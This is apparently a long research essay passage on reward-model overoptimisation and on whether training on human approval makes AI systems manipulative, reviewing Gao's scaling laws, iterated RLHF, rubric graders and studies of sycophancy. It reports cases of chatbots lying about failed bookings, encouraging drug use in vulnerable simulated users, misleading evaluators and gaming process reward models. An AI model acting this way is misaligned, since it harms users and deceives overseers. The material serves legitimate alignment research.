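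Critics of grader optimisation give a more extreme example. They imagine a group of enhanced humans who spend 5,000 years working out how many diamonds a plan would produce over the next century, then write down a number. Human minds are not secure against every possible input, and the number of possible plans is enormous. The critics conclude that some long sequence of actions would impair the whole group, making them stop early and write down a huge number. This argument, like Armstrong's, is about whether such plans exist. Whether a search of practical size would find one depends on how rare they are.

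### One plan in a million

Suppose one in every million of the adviser's drafts is manipulative, with a proxy score of 8 and an intended value of −10. The rest are honest and follow the bell-curve assumptions used earlier, under which more search always helped. The chance that a search of n drafts includes at least one manipulative plan is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^n.

An honest draft has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of scoring above 8, so a manipulative plan wins practically every time it appears.

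| Drafts compared | Chance of a manipulative plan | Best honest plan's score | Best honest plan's value | Average value of the plan Ana gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3.62 | 2.90 | 2.89 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 4.31 | 3.45 | 3.32 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 4.91 | 3.93 | 2.60 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 5.44 | 4.35 | −4.72 |
| 10,000,000 | over 99.99% | 5.92 | 4.74 | −10.00 |

The average value peaks at around 15,000 drafts. Beyond about 350,000, Ana would do better to take the first draft she saw. The averages also don't show how sudden the harm is. At 100,000 drafts, about nine searches in ten give her an excellent month and the rest give her a terrible one. Tests might not reveal the problem either, because a developer who ran a hundred trial searches of 1,000 drafts each would have less than a 10% chance of seeing a manipulative plan.

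Armstrong used similar arithmetic to answer a commenter who saw no reason to think that a narrower search would contain a smaller proportion of acceptable worlds. Armstrong argued that the outcome depends on whether the search includes at least one world of each kind. If one world in 10^100 is acceptable and one in 10^120 is a siren or marketing world, a random search of 10^102 worlds will find about a hundred acceptable ones and almost certainly no bad one. A commenter replied that each draw is just as likely to be bad however many draws there are. That is true, but a bad world ranks first whenever it appears, so a larger search is more likely to select one. Armstrong also agreed that stopping at the first acceptable world would be better than ranking them all.

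Another commenter asked why the world with the highest score should be worse than average. The score and true value may peak in different places without value being low where the score peaks. Armstrong answered that effort spent on one goal is unavailable for another, so a world with as many bananas as possible probably has no apples. This supports giving the manipulative plan a low value, but not one as low as −10. If the plan's value were 0, Ana's average would still fall from 3.55 at 100,000 drafts to 1.60 at a million and almost zero at ten million.

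### Doubts about the example

A search may find gibberish plans before manipulative ones. Reward models favour some odd, low-quality answers, and a gibberish plan that scored 12 would beat a manipulative plan that scored 8. Ana would throw the gibberish away, so it would do her little harm, and the developers would have an obvious fault to fix. Manipulative plans are harder to remove by inspection, because the people checking the top-scoring plans may like them.

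The approval model may also have learned that people resent manipulation. Crude flattery annoys many raters, and the Anthropic model that Sharma and colleagues tested did not show the preference for disempowering replies that raw user ratings would suggest. Suppose manipulative plans score 4 on average instead of 8, with a standard deviation of 2 because the model detects some kinds of manipulation better than others. A manipulative plan then wins about 3% of searches with 100,000 drafts, 21% with a million and 80% with ten million. Scoring manipulation lower makes moderate searches much safer, but very large searches still go wrong because they select the manipulative plans that the model fails to detect.

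Manipulation takes effort and may not work. Carroll, Chan and colleagues note that a system has little incentive to change people who are hard to change. But an adviser can send thirty flattering messages with almost no effort, and there is growing evidence that AI can shift people's views. Tomašev and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4, given basic facts about the person it was addressing, was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time. In another study, short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. That change was for the better, but it shows that a brief exchange can have a lasting effect on beliefs.

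Nobody knows whether one in a million is the right proportion. Anthropic found severe potential for distorting a user's picture of reality in roughly one in 1,300 conversations. If Ana's drafts were manipulative that often, a search of 1,000 drafts would include at least one manipulative draft about 54% of the time. The comparison is loose, since many of those users kept asking for validation over dozens of exchanges. Potential for harm was also much more common in conversations about relationships than in conversations about education and careers, and Ana's month involves both.

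The proportion of manipulative drafts may also rise during reinforcement learning. If each round doubled it, ten rounds would raise it from one in a million to about one in a thousand.

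## Measuring how far score and quality come apart

The one-in-a-million manipulative plan was an assumption. To find out how a real approval model behaves under search, we have to compare its scores with true quality at many search strengths, and each comparison takes many human ratings. Gao and colleagues used a model in place of the human raters to avoid collecting so many.

### A model in place of the rater

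Their gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, and they treated its score as the truth. A language model wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and they always labeled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They held back a tenth of the resulting 100,000 synthetic comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy approval models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they searched for answers that scored highly on each proxy, using best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. They scaled gold scores so that the average answer before any search scored 0 and an answer one standard deviation better scored 1.

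The gold model is deliberately much larger than most of the proxies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which uses the same method to test groups of approval models, explains that real human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture, so the proxy should likewise be unable to copy the gold model perfectly.

As search pressure grew, the proxy score kept rising while the average gold score rose, peaked and fell. The pattern was much less regular on individual questions. For example, with a 12-million-parameter proxy and the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge". Out of 100, it was a description of a tornado, which had a higher proxy score than the sponge (0.90 against 0.23) but a much lower gold score (−0.34 against 0.48). Out of 30,000, it was an answer about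 a pothole, whose gold score of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's. Most people would presumably prefer the sponge, so the gold model has errors of its own.

### Two curves and their peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised system and the starting one. For best-of-n, the average gold score followed

gold score = d × (α − β × d),

and for reinforcement learning it followed

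gold score = d × (α − β × ln d).

Here α sets how quickly quality rises at first and β how quickly the gains erode. Their values depend on the proxy and on the method of search. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying different shapes, not by deriving them from theory. But they chose the best-of-n formula using searches of up to 1,000 drafts, before running searches of up to 60,000. The formula predicted the new results well, which is better evidence than a close fit to data they already had.

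The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very near the start, because its slope there is infinite. The researchers also found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score. The two laws therefore predict the quality of the answers, but not how large the gap between score and quality will become.

Quality peaks where a little more distance adds nothing, which is where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

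d = α/2β,

and the gold score there is α²/4β. For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β ln d − β, so the peak is at

d = e^(α/β − 1).

If α = 0.8 and β = 0.15 for a best-of-n search, the peak is at d = 0.8/0.3 = 2.67, which is a KL divergence of about 7.1 nats. Reaching it takes about 3,300 candidates, by the formula for best-of-n's distance. These coefficients are illustrative and don't come from an experiment.

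| Drafts compared | KL divergence (nats) | Gold score | Share of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.74 | 69% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 0.98 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1.06 | 99% |
| 3,300 | 7.1 | 1.07 | 100% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.03 | 97% |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 0.94 | 88% |

The curve is very flat near its peak. An adviser that stopped at 100 drafts would give up 8% of the possible gain, and one that stopped at 1,000 would give up less than 1%. This doesn't depend much on the coefficients, because under this formula half the peak distance always brings three quarters of the possible gain. Someone who is unsure where the peak lies can therefore stop well short of it and lose little. Overshooting also does little harm at first. With these coefficients, the search would have to reach about six trillion drafts before Ana did no better than with a random one.

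This decline is much gentler than the one that rare manipulative plans produced, but the two results are consistent. A gold-model curve averages over many prompts, so a few terrible winners among many good ones look like a slight general decline. Rare plans may also not turn up at all, since a search of 60,000 drafts would include a one-in-a-million plan only about 6% of the time.

Reinforcement learning is harder to judge from a fitted curve, because the KL divergence at which quality peaks depends exponentially on α/β. With illustrative values of α = 0.8 and β = 0.3, quality peaks at 28 nats, but with β = 0.25 it peaks at 81 nats. A small error in estimating β from early training could therefore misplace the peak by a factor of three. The two methods look more alike when plotted against the proxy score instead of KL divergence. Reinforcement learning then starts with a larger gap between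 proxy and gold scores but reaches a higher gold peak.

### What moved the peak

Larger proxies tracked quality better under optimisation. With the answering system fixed at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons, β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, while α barely changed under reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to answers unlike anything in the proxy's training data. For example, in other experiments they had seen optimised systems write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

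More data also helped, but only above a threshold of about 2,000 comparisons. Below it, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Above it, more data raised gold scores and reduced overoptimization, though Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect. Four passes over the same comparisons gave the same gold score as one pass, but one pass over four times as many comparisons gave a substantially higher score.

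In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how the peak gold score grows with the amount of training data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion, and they trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they searched up to 8,192 drafts and recorded the highest average gold score. This peak grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each tenfold increase in data raised it by a little less than the one before. For the smallest proxy this fit had an R² of 0.992, although a plain logarithm did nearly as well (0.990). Growth in proportion to the data fitted badly (0.571).

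They also proved bounds for a simplified model in which answers have independent, normally distributed quality. In that model, the KL divergence worth allowing grows with the logarithm of the number of comparison ratings. Collecting ten times as many ratings justifies comparing roughly three to ten times as many drafts. So a developer who wants Ana's adviser to compare a thousand times as many drafts would need between a thousand and a million times as many ratings. The model contains no rare, badly overrated plans, so the developer may need even more.

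The size of the answering system had little effect on overoptimization. Gao and colleagues compared systems of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with better answers and gained less from the search, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. They had expected a larger system to overoptimize substantially faster.

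Two sizes are a small sample, and a later experiment points the other way. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained systems to write stories, using approval models that read two stories and write a verdict. When the approval model reasoned before its verdict, the gold rating of a system with 8 billion parameters peaked at around step 130 of training. A system with 4 billion peaked at around step 320, and two smaller ones peaked near the end of the run. This experiment tracked training steps rather than KL divergence, so the two results are not directly comparable, and it remains open whether a more capable adviser would find the flaws in an approval model sooner.

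Adding a penalty on KL divergence let the system reach a higher proxy score at any given divergence but brought no measurable gain in gold score. The penalty had the same effect on quality as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result could be particularly sensitive to their training settings.

### Accuracy is a poor guide

A developer choosing between approval models will naturally look at how often each agrees with ratings held back from training. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that this works. Models with equal error on held-back comparisons seemed about equally robust to search, whatever their size and training data.

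Raychev and colleagues found cases where testing approval models on ordinary answers did not predict which would hold up when a system optimised against them. They compared models that only give a verdict with models that reason first. The reasoning models agreed more often with the gold model on a fixed set of story pairs, at every size. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, systems trained against the verdict-only models reached a higher gold rating. Among the reasoning models, a version that was 79.2% accurate also gave better training results than a later version that was 82.3% accurate. The researchers trained the two kinds of model differently, so reasoning itself may not have caused the difference between them.

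### The same pattern in other kinds of training

Some developers skip the approval model. Direct alignment methods such as direct preference optimization train the system on the recorded choices, making preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tests three such methods on summaries and measures quality by how often GPT-4 prefers the system's summary to a human one. Quality still rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. With a loose limit on KL divergence, it peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the data. Gao's reinforcement learning formula fitted these curves well, but so did a quadratic in d, which is the shape of the best-of-n formula, so the data don't show which formula is right. Removing the separate approval model evidently doesn't remove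 the problem, because the system still learns an imperfect picture of what people prefer.

Another approach is to retrain the approval model on ratings of the system's latest answers. Gao and colleagues derive from their formula that if a system covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a fresh approval model for each, and the coefficients stay the same, its gold score ends up β × d × ln k higher than with a single round. The second round adds 0.69 × βd, the third 0.41 × βd and the fourth 0.29 × βd, so the benefit of each extra round should shrink quickly.

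*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In the first round, gold scores turned negative beyond a distance of about 200 nats. By the fourth, they stayed positive even at large distances. Most of the gains came within three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimization remained after four in every variant tested. The most robust recipe kept all the old comparisons and restarted the system from its original state each round. When the same system was trained continuously instead, it overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover.

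Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that retraining can even make matters worse, because the system's own answers become the approval model's next training data. If the system has settled on poor answers that the approval model overrates, retraining on those answers can reinforce the error. In their small-scale tests, this was most likely when the approval model was too simple to represent true quality. Based on the evidence from Wolf and colleagues, retraining is probably still better than not retraining, but the benefit depends on a rater who marks the bad answers down and an approval model that can learn from those ratings.

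Many developers now use a language model as a grader that checks each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained systems this way on medical and science questions and compared the grader's verdicts with those of a panel of three stronger models from different companies. With a weak grader, the training score climbed while the panel's score levelled off. Of the criteria that the weak grader had newly begun to credit on medical questions, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a stronger grader, that share stayed between 15% and 21%. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that, in a similar set-up, a stronger grader's score rose and then fell while the training grader's score kept improving. If the training grader were only too generous by a fixed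 amount, the two scores would rise and fall together.

The gap between score and quality is widest with process reward models, which score each step of a piece of reasoning. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on problems from a mathematics competition, using only a process reward model's score as the reward. Against one process reward model, the score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 out of 1, while the share of correct answers never exceeded 4%. Against another, the score reached 1.0 within a hundred steps while accuracy fell to zero, because the language model had learned to write only a single sentence promising to solve the problem step by step. The small model had little accuracy to lose, so the experiment is better evidence that a score can rise without quality than that quality is destroyed. Since each problem has a known answer,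 accuracy can be measured without a gold model.

### A rater that nothing can persuade

Processing messages doesn't change a gold model's parameters, so it gives the thirtieth flattering message the same score it would have given that message if it had come first. The experiments therefore measure how far the approval model is from the rater, but not how far the rater is from intended value.

Suppose a gold model reproduced Ana's day-thirty ratings perfectly. Of her three overrated plans, it would give a low score only to the forty-page workbook. It would score the misleading savings estimate and the month of flattery highly, because Ana does, so both would count as quality on the curve. A gold model trained on people's on-screen comparisons of plans would probably overrate the workbook too.

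Gao and colleagues acknowledge a second source of overoptimization, the mismatch between the labels and what people actually intend, and call its absence from their experiments the main limitation of their work. Their example is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. The remedies that worked in these experiments bring the proxy closer to the gold model, so they don't address this mismatch.

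If search also selects for the rater's mistakes, intended value will probably peak with less search than the gold score does. The gold score's peak is then better treated as an upper limit on search than as a safe setting.

One partial check is to use a different judge. Raychev and colleagues had a different, larger model compare 80 pairs of stories from their two kinds of training, and it chose the story from the gold model's favoured kind in only 42. They also found that in one of the systems with verdict-only training, 94% of the stories at the peak of its gold score opened with the same line. Their gold model came from the same family as their proxies and was trained on Reddit votes on human-written stories, so there was no particular reason to expect it to penalise this repetition.

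Another check is to have judges compare whole answers without the rubric. When Mahmoud and colleagues did this with strong judges, the judges preferred the original system to the one trained with the stronger grader. The trained system's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Here the grader applied its criteria fairly well, and the problem was that the criteria were incomplete.

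Both checks can catch a bias that one judge has and another lacks, but neither involves a judge who has spent a month with the adviser. Measuring the effect of that exposure requires raters whose judgement the system can alter, and a separate record of how well the system served them.

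## Testing whether training on approval produces manipulation

A test for manipulation needs a rater whom the system can influence and an independent measure of truth or welfare. Both the ratings and that measure should be taken before training as well as after, since many chatbots already flatter people. Ana's adviser would fail such a test if training raised her ratings without improving her monthly finances, as judged by someone who had seen her full budget and never read the adviser's morning messages.

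Nobody seems to have fully tested whether training on approval produces manipulation. The closest evidence comes from simulated users, paid evaluators who judge each answer for a few minutes, and live products where the company measured approval but not welfare.

### Simulated users who can be won over

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which language models played the users. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the chatbot talked to the simulated users, who rated its replies. The researchers then trained it on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings and repeated the process with the new version until the ratings stopped rising.

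They trained with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single reply. It raises the probability of replies people liked and lowers the probability of replies they disliked. Companies get this feedback free from their users, whereas the Bradley-Terry method needs someone to compare two replies to the same request.

The researchers built four settings. In the therapy setting, a user describes a temptation, such as taking drugs, and approves if the chatbot supports giving in. The chatbot learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence, and sometimes gave advice on how to do so. In the political setting, it learned to agree strongly with the user's views, however extreme, though it often agreed even before training.

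In the booking setting, the user asks for a flight or something similar, and the booking tool returns an error that only the chatbot can see. Users tended to rate the chatbot badly when it mentioned the error. It learned to claim that the booking had gone through, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to talk the user out of the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

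The advice setting is the closest to Ana's month. Simulated users were unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and far more users went ahead. It gained approval by changing what users did before they rated it.

Before training, the chatbot behaved almost entirely well, except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. The speed surprised the researchers because KTO does no planning and could only reinforce what the chatbot happened to try. Training had the same effect on Google's Gemma 2 models, which had up to 27 billion parameters.

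Williams and colleagues also tested conversations of up to ten steps, where influence should in theory earn more reward. They found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps, and attributed this to unstable training. The experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether a thirty-day plan is more dangerous than a single reply.

A larger reservation is that the researchers built the weakness into the simulated patients by telling them, in effect, to reward encouragement. They also acknowledge that the advice setting is unrealistic. The results can't show how many real people would thank a chatbot for encouraging a relapse, but they do show that training on ratings can teach a model to find such people where they exist.

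The experiment also trained directly on the simulated users' ratings, without a separate approval model to predict them. All the harm therefore came from the difference between what users approved of and what was good for them. In the gold-model experiments, by contrast, the only possible error was in predicting the rater.

### Two vulnerable users in a hundred

It is implausible that every therapy user would reward encouragement to take drugs, so the researchers mixed two kinds of patient. Some had background notes suggesting that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and others had notes suggesting that they made their own decisions. Only the first kind approved of harmful advice.

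Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in those users while giving the others proper advice. Two patients with almost identical stories got opposite replies because of one line about their character. This happened even when the notes about users didn't call anyone gullible. Training favours this outcome because no single way of talking wins approval from both groups.

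The share of vulnerable people in real use could be lower. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 Claude conversations, although a vulnerable person won't necessarily reward bad advice. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none of them. At one in 300, that chance is 85%.

Standard benchmarks were no better at detecting the manipulation. Williams and colleagues ran public tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language. Scores often barely changed even for chatbots trained entirely on vulnerable users, and with 2% vulnerable users they matched the original chatbot's. General tests rarely contain the cues that trigger the harmful replies. To find those replies, a developer would have to examine conversations like those in training, which outsiders usually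 can't do.

### Safeguards that moved the problem

The researchers then tried to prevent the harm by mixing publicly available safety data into every round of training, up to 75% of the total. In the therapy setting this hardly reduced the harmful replies but improved the benchmark scores, so a company that relied on those scores would have thought the problem was shrinking.

They also had a stronger language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried a general instruction, a written set of principles, a five-point harm scale, and a version that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best everywhere.

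In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead. This is harder to catch because each reply looks like ordinary caution. In the therapy setting, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to give harmful advice by training on the borderline ones that got through.

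When the researchers let the chatbot write private notes before replying, the notes almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. They often also showed a willingness to deceive the user for the user's benefit. A monitor looking for hostile motives would miss most of this, but one looking for plans to deceive might catch much of it.

### Human evaluators with three minutes

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested real people, using tasks with known answers so that their measure of truth did not depend on the evaluators. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training a system on people's approval.

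In the reading task, a system picked one of two possible answers to a question about a long passage and argued for it. In the programming task, it wrote code to solve a problem. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students, who judged whether the system's output was correct and earned more for correct judgments. Readers had the passage and three minutes per question, and programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. None of them knew whether an answer came from the system before training or after.

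The reading system trained against one of two approval models. One imitated people's judgements of arguments in this task, and the other was based on public votes comparing chatbots. The programming system was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study mostly wrote a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and training signal | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
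|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific approval model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general approval model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. With only two answers to choose from, an error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance. The readers did little better than chance before training, so three minutes was probably too little time for the task even with honest arguments.

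The figures also give a rough idea of where the new errors came from. If correctness had stayed exactly the same, about 11 of the 15.6 extra points of error in the top row would come from approving wrong answers and about 5 from rejecting right ones. In programming, nearly all the extra error would come from approving wrong programs, as one would expect if training had taught the system to make bad code look good. With the task-specific approval model, people seem to have become worse at judging the arguments, whether the answer was right or wrong.

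The trained reading system invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming system wrote tangled code that evaluators could not easily read, so they had to rely on their own tests. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests, while the untrained system's program passed 58.3% of the official tests.

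Wen and colleagues checked some other explanations. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors after the system was trained, so a few gullible people don't account for the result. Evaluators spent as much time on the trained system's output as on the original's, or slightly more. When they rewarded correctness directly, correctness rose and the system's wrong answers misled people far less often. A detector that uses a model's internal activity had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on their system.

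### The dispute over the set-up

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, December 2025) argued that much of this result probably came from serious bugs. The critics, including Carroll, who had also co-led the study with simulated users, do not doubt that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. They argue that this experiment provides little evidence about how often standard training produces misleading behavior. They published a version in the 2026 blog track of ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

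Chandna and colleagues found that the approval models in the reading task never saw the passage. The models scored a question, two answers and an argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was. The system in training saw only the first few hundred tokens (word fragments) of each passage, because the code cut off the rest. The full passages averaged about 5,000 tokens. When the researchers asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages still settled the question, it judged that 86 to 88% did not. Given such a passage, the system could only guess and then argue persuasively for its guess. When they reran the original code, the trained system answered with the same letter about 98% of the time. In the programming task, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

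They then repaired the reading task with the general approval model by giving the system and the approval model the full passage, switching to a newer language model that could read it, and asking for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the approval score rose, and the sign of manipulation disappeared.

This doesn't entirely settle what caused the original result. When the critics reintroduced the missing-text flaw but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the score no longer rose while accuracy fell. In their summary, the critics attribute the original effect entirely to the missing information, which their own comparison doesn't support. The newer language model or the new instructions must have mattered as well, so the effect was fragile.

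They also reran only one of the three settings, and without human evaluators. The rise from 42.9% to 58.5% comes from the task-specific approval model, which they did not retest. They reasonably argue that this model has the same flaw, since it was never given the passage either.

The original team replied that the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators with little time can't check a long article and widely used training software often shortens texts. They also said they had neither asked for deception nor explicitly rewarded it. Chandna and colleagues answered that the paper never mentions these choices and presents its training as standard practice. They added that the judges in the earlier work the paper drew on had other help, such as a tool for checking quotations.

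The critics are right that a developer training a system to answer questions about a text would want to supply the text. Ana's case is less clear, because an approval model that scores her savings plan may lack information about her health insurance or pension even if the code works correctly. The experiment is weak evidence about ordinary training and somewhat better evidence about approval models that can't check the facts. Even for those models, the rerun with missing text suggests that the harm doesn't always follow.

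### Paid annotators and users

The critics treat the approval of paid annotators as importantly different from that of users, and the simulated-user study suggests why. A system usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. But users reveal a great deal in conversation, as Ana does to her adviser about her job, her friends and her doubts, and the system can adapt to what it learns.

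Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, suggest another reason. People may prefer answers that match their own beliefs, and someone whose question contains a mistake will often believe it. An annotator rating other people's conversations is less likely to believe it. The paper conjectures that training on ratings from the people who wrote the questions produces more flattery than training on annotators' ratings, but does not test this.

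### Searching against a taste for agreement

They mainly study what happens as a system searches harder against a fixed approval model. In best-of-n, selection multiplies each draft's probability by a factor that depends on its rank, as in the calculation of best-of-n's distance from the starting distribution. They prove that a trait becomes more common exactly when drafts with the trait have a higher average factor than drafts without it. When the system picks from two drafts, the whole ranking affects this comparison, but when it picks from a thousand, only the top few thousandths matter much.

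Testing with a small amount of search can therefore mislead a developer about what a large amount would produce. Suppose Ana wrongly believes that her savings would last a year. Of the adviser's drafts, 80% correct her, and all of these score 1. The other 20% agree with her. Most of those are clumsy and score 0, but one in twenty is polished and scores 2.

| Drafts compared | Chance that the winner agrees with Ana |
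|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 4 | 4% |
| 32 | 28% |
| 100 | 63% |

On average, this approval model scores correction much higher than flattery, and selecting from four drafts seems to eliminate the adviser's flattery. With a hundred drafts, however, the polished 1% dominates. Shapira and colleagues argue more generally that the average gap in score predicts the effect of weak optimisation, while rare, very high-scoring replies can reverse that effect under strong optimisation.

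They then tested real approval models. They took factual questions and added a wrong suggestion from the user, or had the user challenge the system's first answer. For each prompt, a system wrote 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and publicly available approval models scored them. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. As n grew, best-of-n made a chatbot agree more often on those prompts and less often on the rest. The chatbot also agreed more after reinforcement learning than before it.

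The questions have known answers, so the measure of truth is sound. But the researchers collected no new ratings, so they can't tell whether people would have preferred the agreeing replies or whether the approval models mispredicted people's preferences.

As a remedy, they propose subtracting a penalty when the model agrees with a mistaken user. They prove the size of the smallest sufficient penalty but leave testing the remedy to others. The penalty requires a detector that can recognise agreement, including agreement expressed through selective framing, and they warn that training against the detector could exploit its errors too.

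They also see their analysis as an argument for feedback that doesn't come from people, such as written rules. However, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that when automated rubrics express support or courtesy through validation and deference, training can amplify validation and deference in the system's behaviour. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of 17 language models in which alignment training increased sycophancy, but larger scale and reasoning training made models more resistant to it.

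### Hearts and thumbs

Two companies have described what happened when they trained on the reactions of real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained an approval model to predict whether a user would put a heart on a message from the company's chatbot. Users do this for about one message in a thousand. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the real change in hearts.

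They then trained a 70-billion-parameter chatbot on a mixture of signals for helpfulness, safety and hearts, repeatedly keeping the best of four replies. They gave hearts no weight in one version, a small weight in another and a larger weight in a third, and tested each on at least a million prompts from live users. Hearts rose by 9.7% with the small weight and 28% with the larger one. The score from the helpfulness model, which they had trained on expert annotators' choices, fell by 4% and 16%.

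The chatbot became more cheerful and more likely to say goodbye. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart. The share of replies containing the word rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye at every turn to a user who was typing gibberish. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

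In the live test, the approval model still predicted the direction of users' reactions correctly after the chatbot had trained against it. This doesn't show manipulation, since people may simply like a warmer tone, and the independent measure is only another approval model. The researchers chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to return, but a flattering chatbot could also bring users back. Caution is still warranted because hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, and Sharma and colleagues found the potential for harm to be unusually common on the topic of relationships.

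OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of the chatbot changes over time.

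In a later, more specific account, OpenAI said the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It still considers the ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but says that user feedback can favour agreeable replies. This is an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish a version trained without the ratings for comparison.

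The release process also had no independent test for sycophancy. Automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' positive signals. A trial that measures approval will favour a system that has learned to win approval, whatever the method. OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behavioural problems block a release even when the trial looks good.

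### Which gap each result shows

Most of these results involve a misled person or a mispredicted rating. Only the advice setting involves a change in the person.

| Evidence | Gap | Change in a person |
|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, booking | Misleads the user about a hidden error | None |
| Williams and colleagues, therapy and politics | Closest to misleading: feeds a wish or opinion the user already has | None needed |
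| Williams and colleagues, advice | Changes the user, who then rates more highly | Simulated, within one conversation |
| Wen and colleagues | Misleads evaluators, in a disputed set-up | Not measured |
| Chandna and colleagues, repaired reading task | None: score and accuracy rose together | Not tested |
| Shapira and colleagues | Misprediction or misled raters, without new ratings to tell which | Not tested |
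| Han and colleagues | Probably misprediction for the goodbyes; the rest may be real liking | Not tested |
| OpenAI | Misleads through flattery | Not measured |

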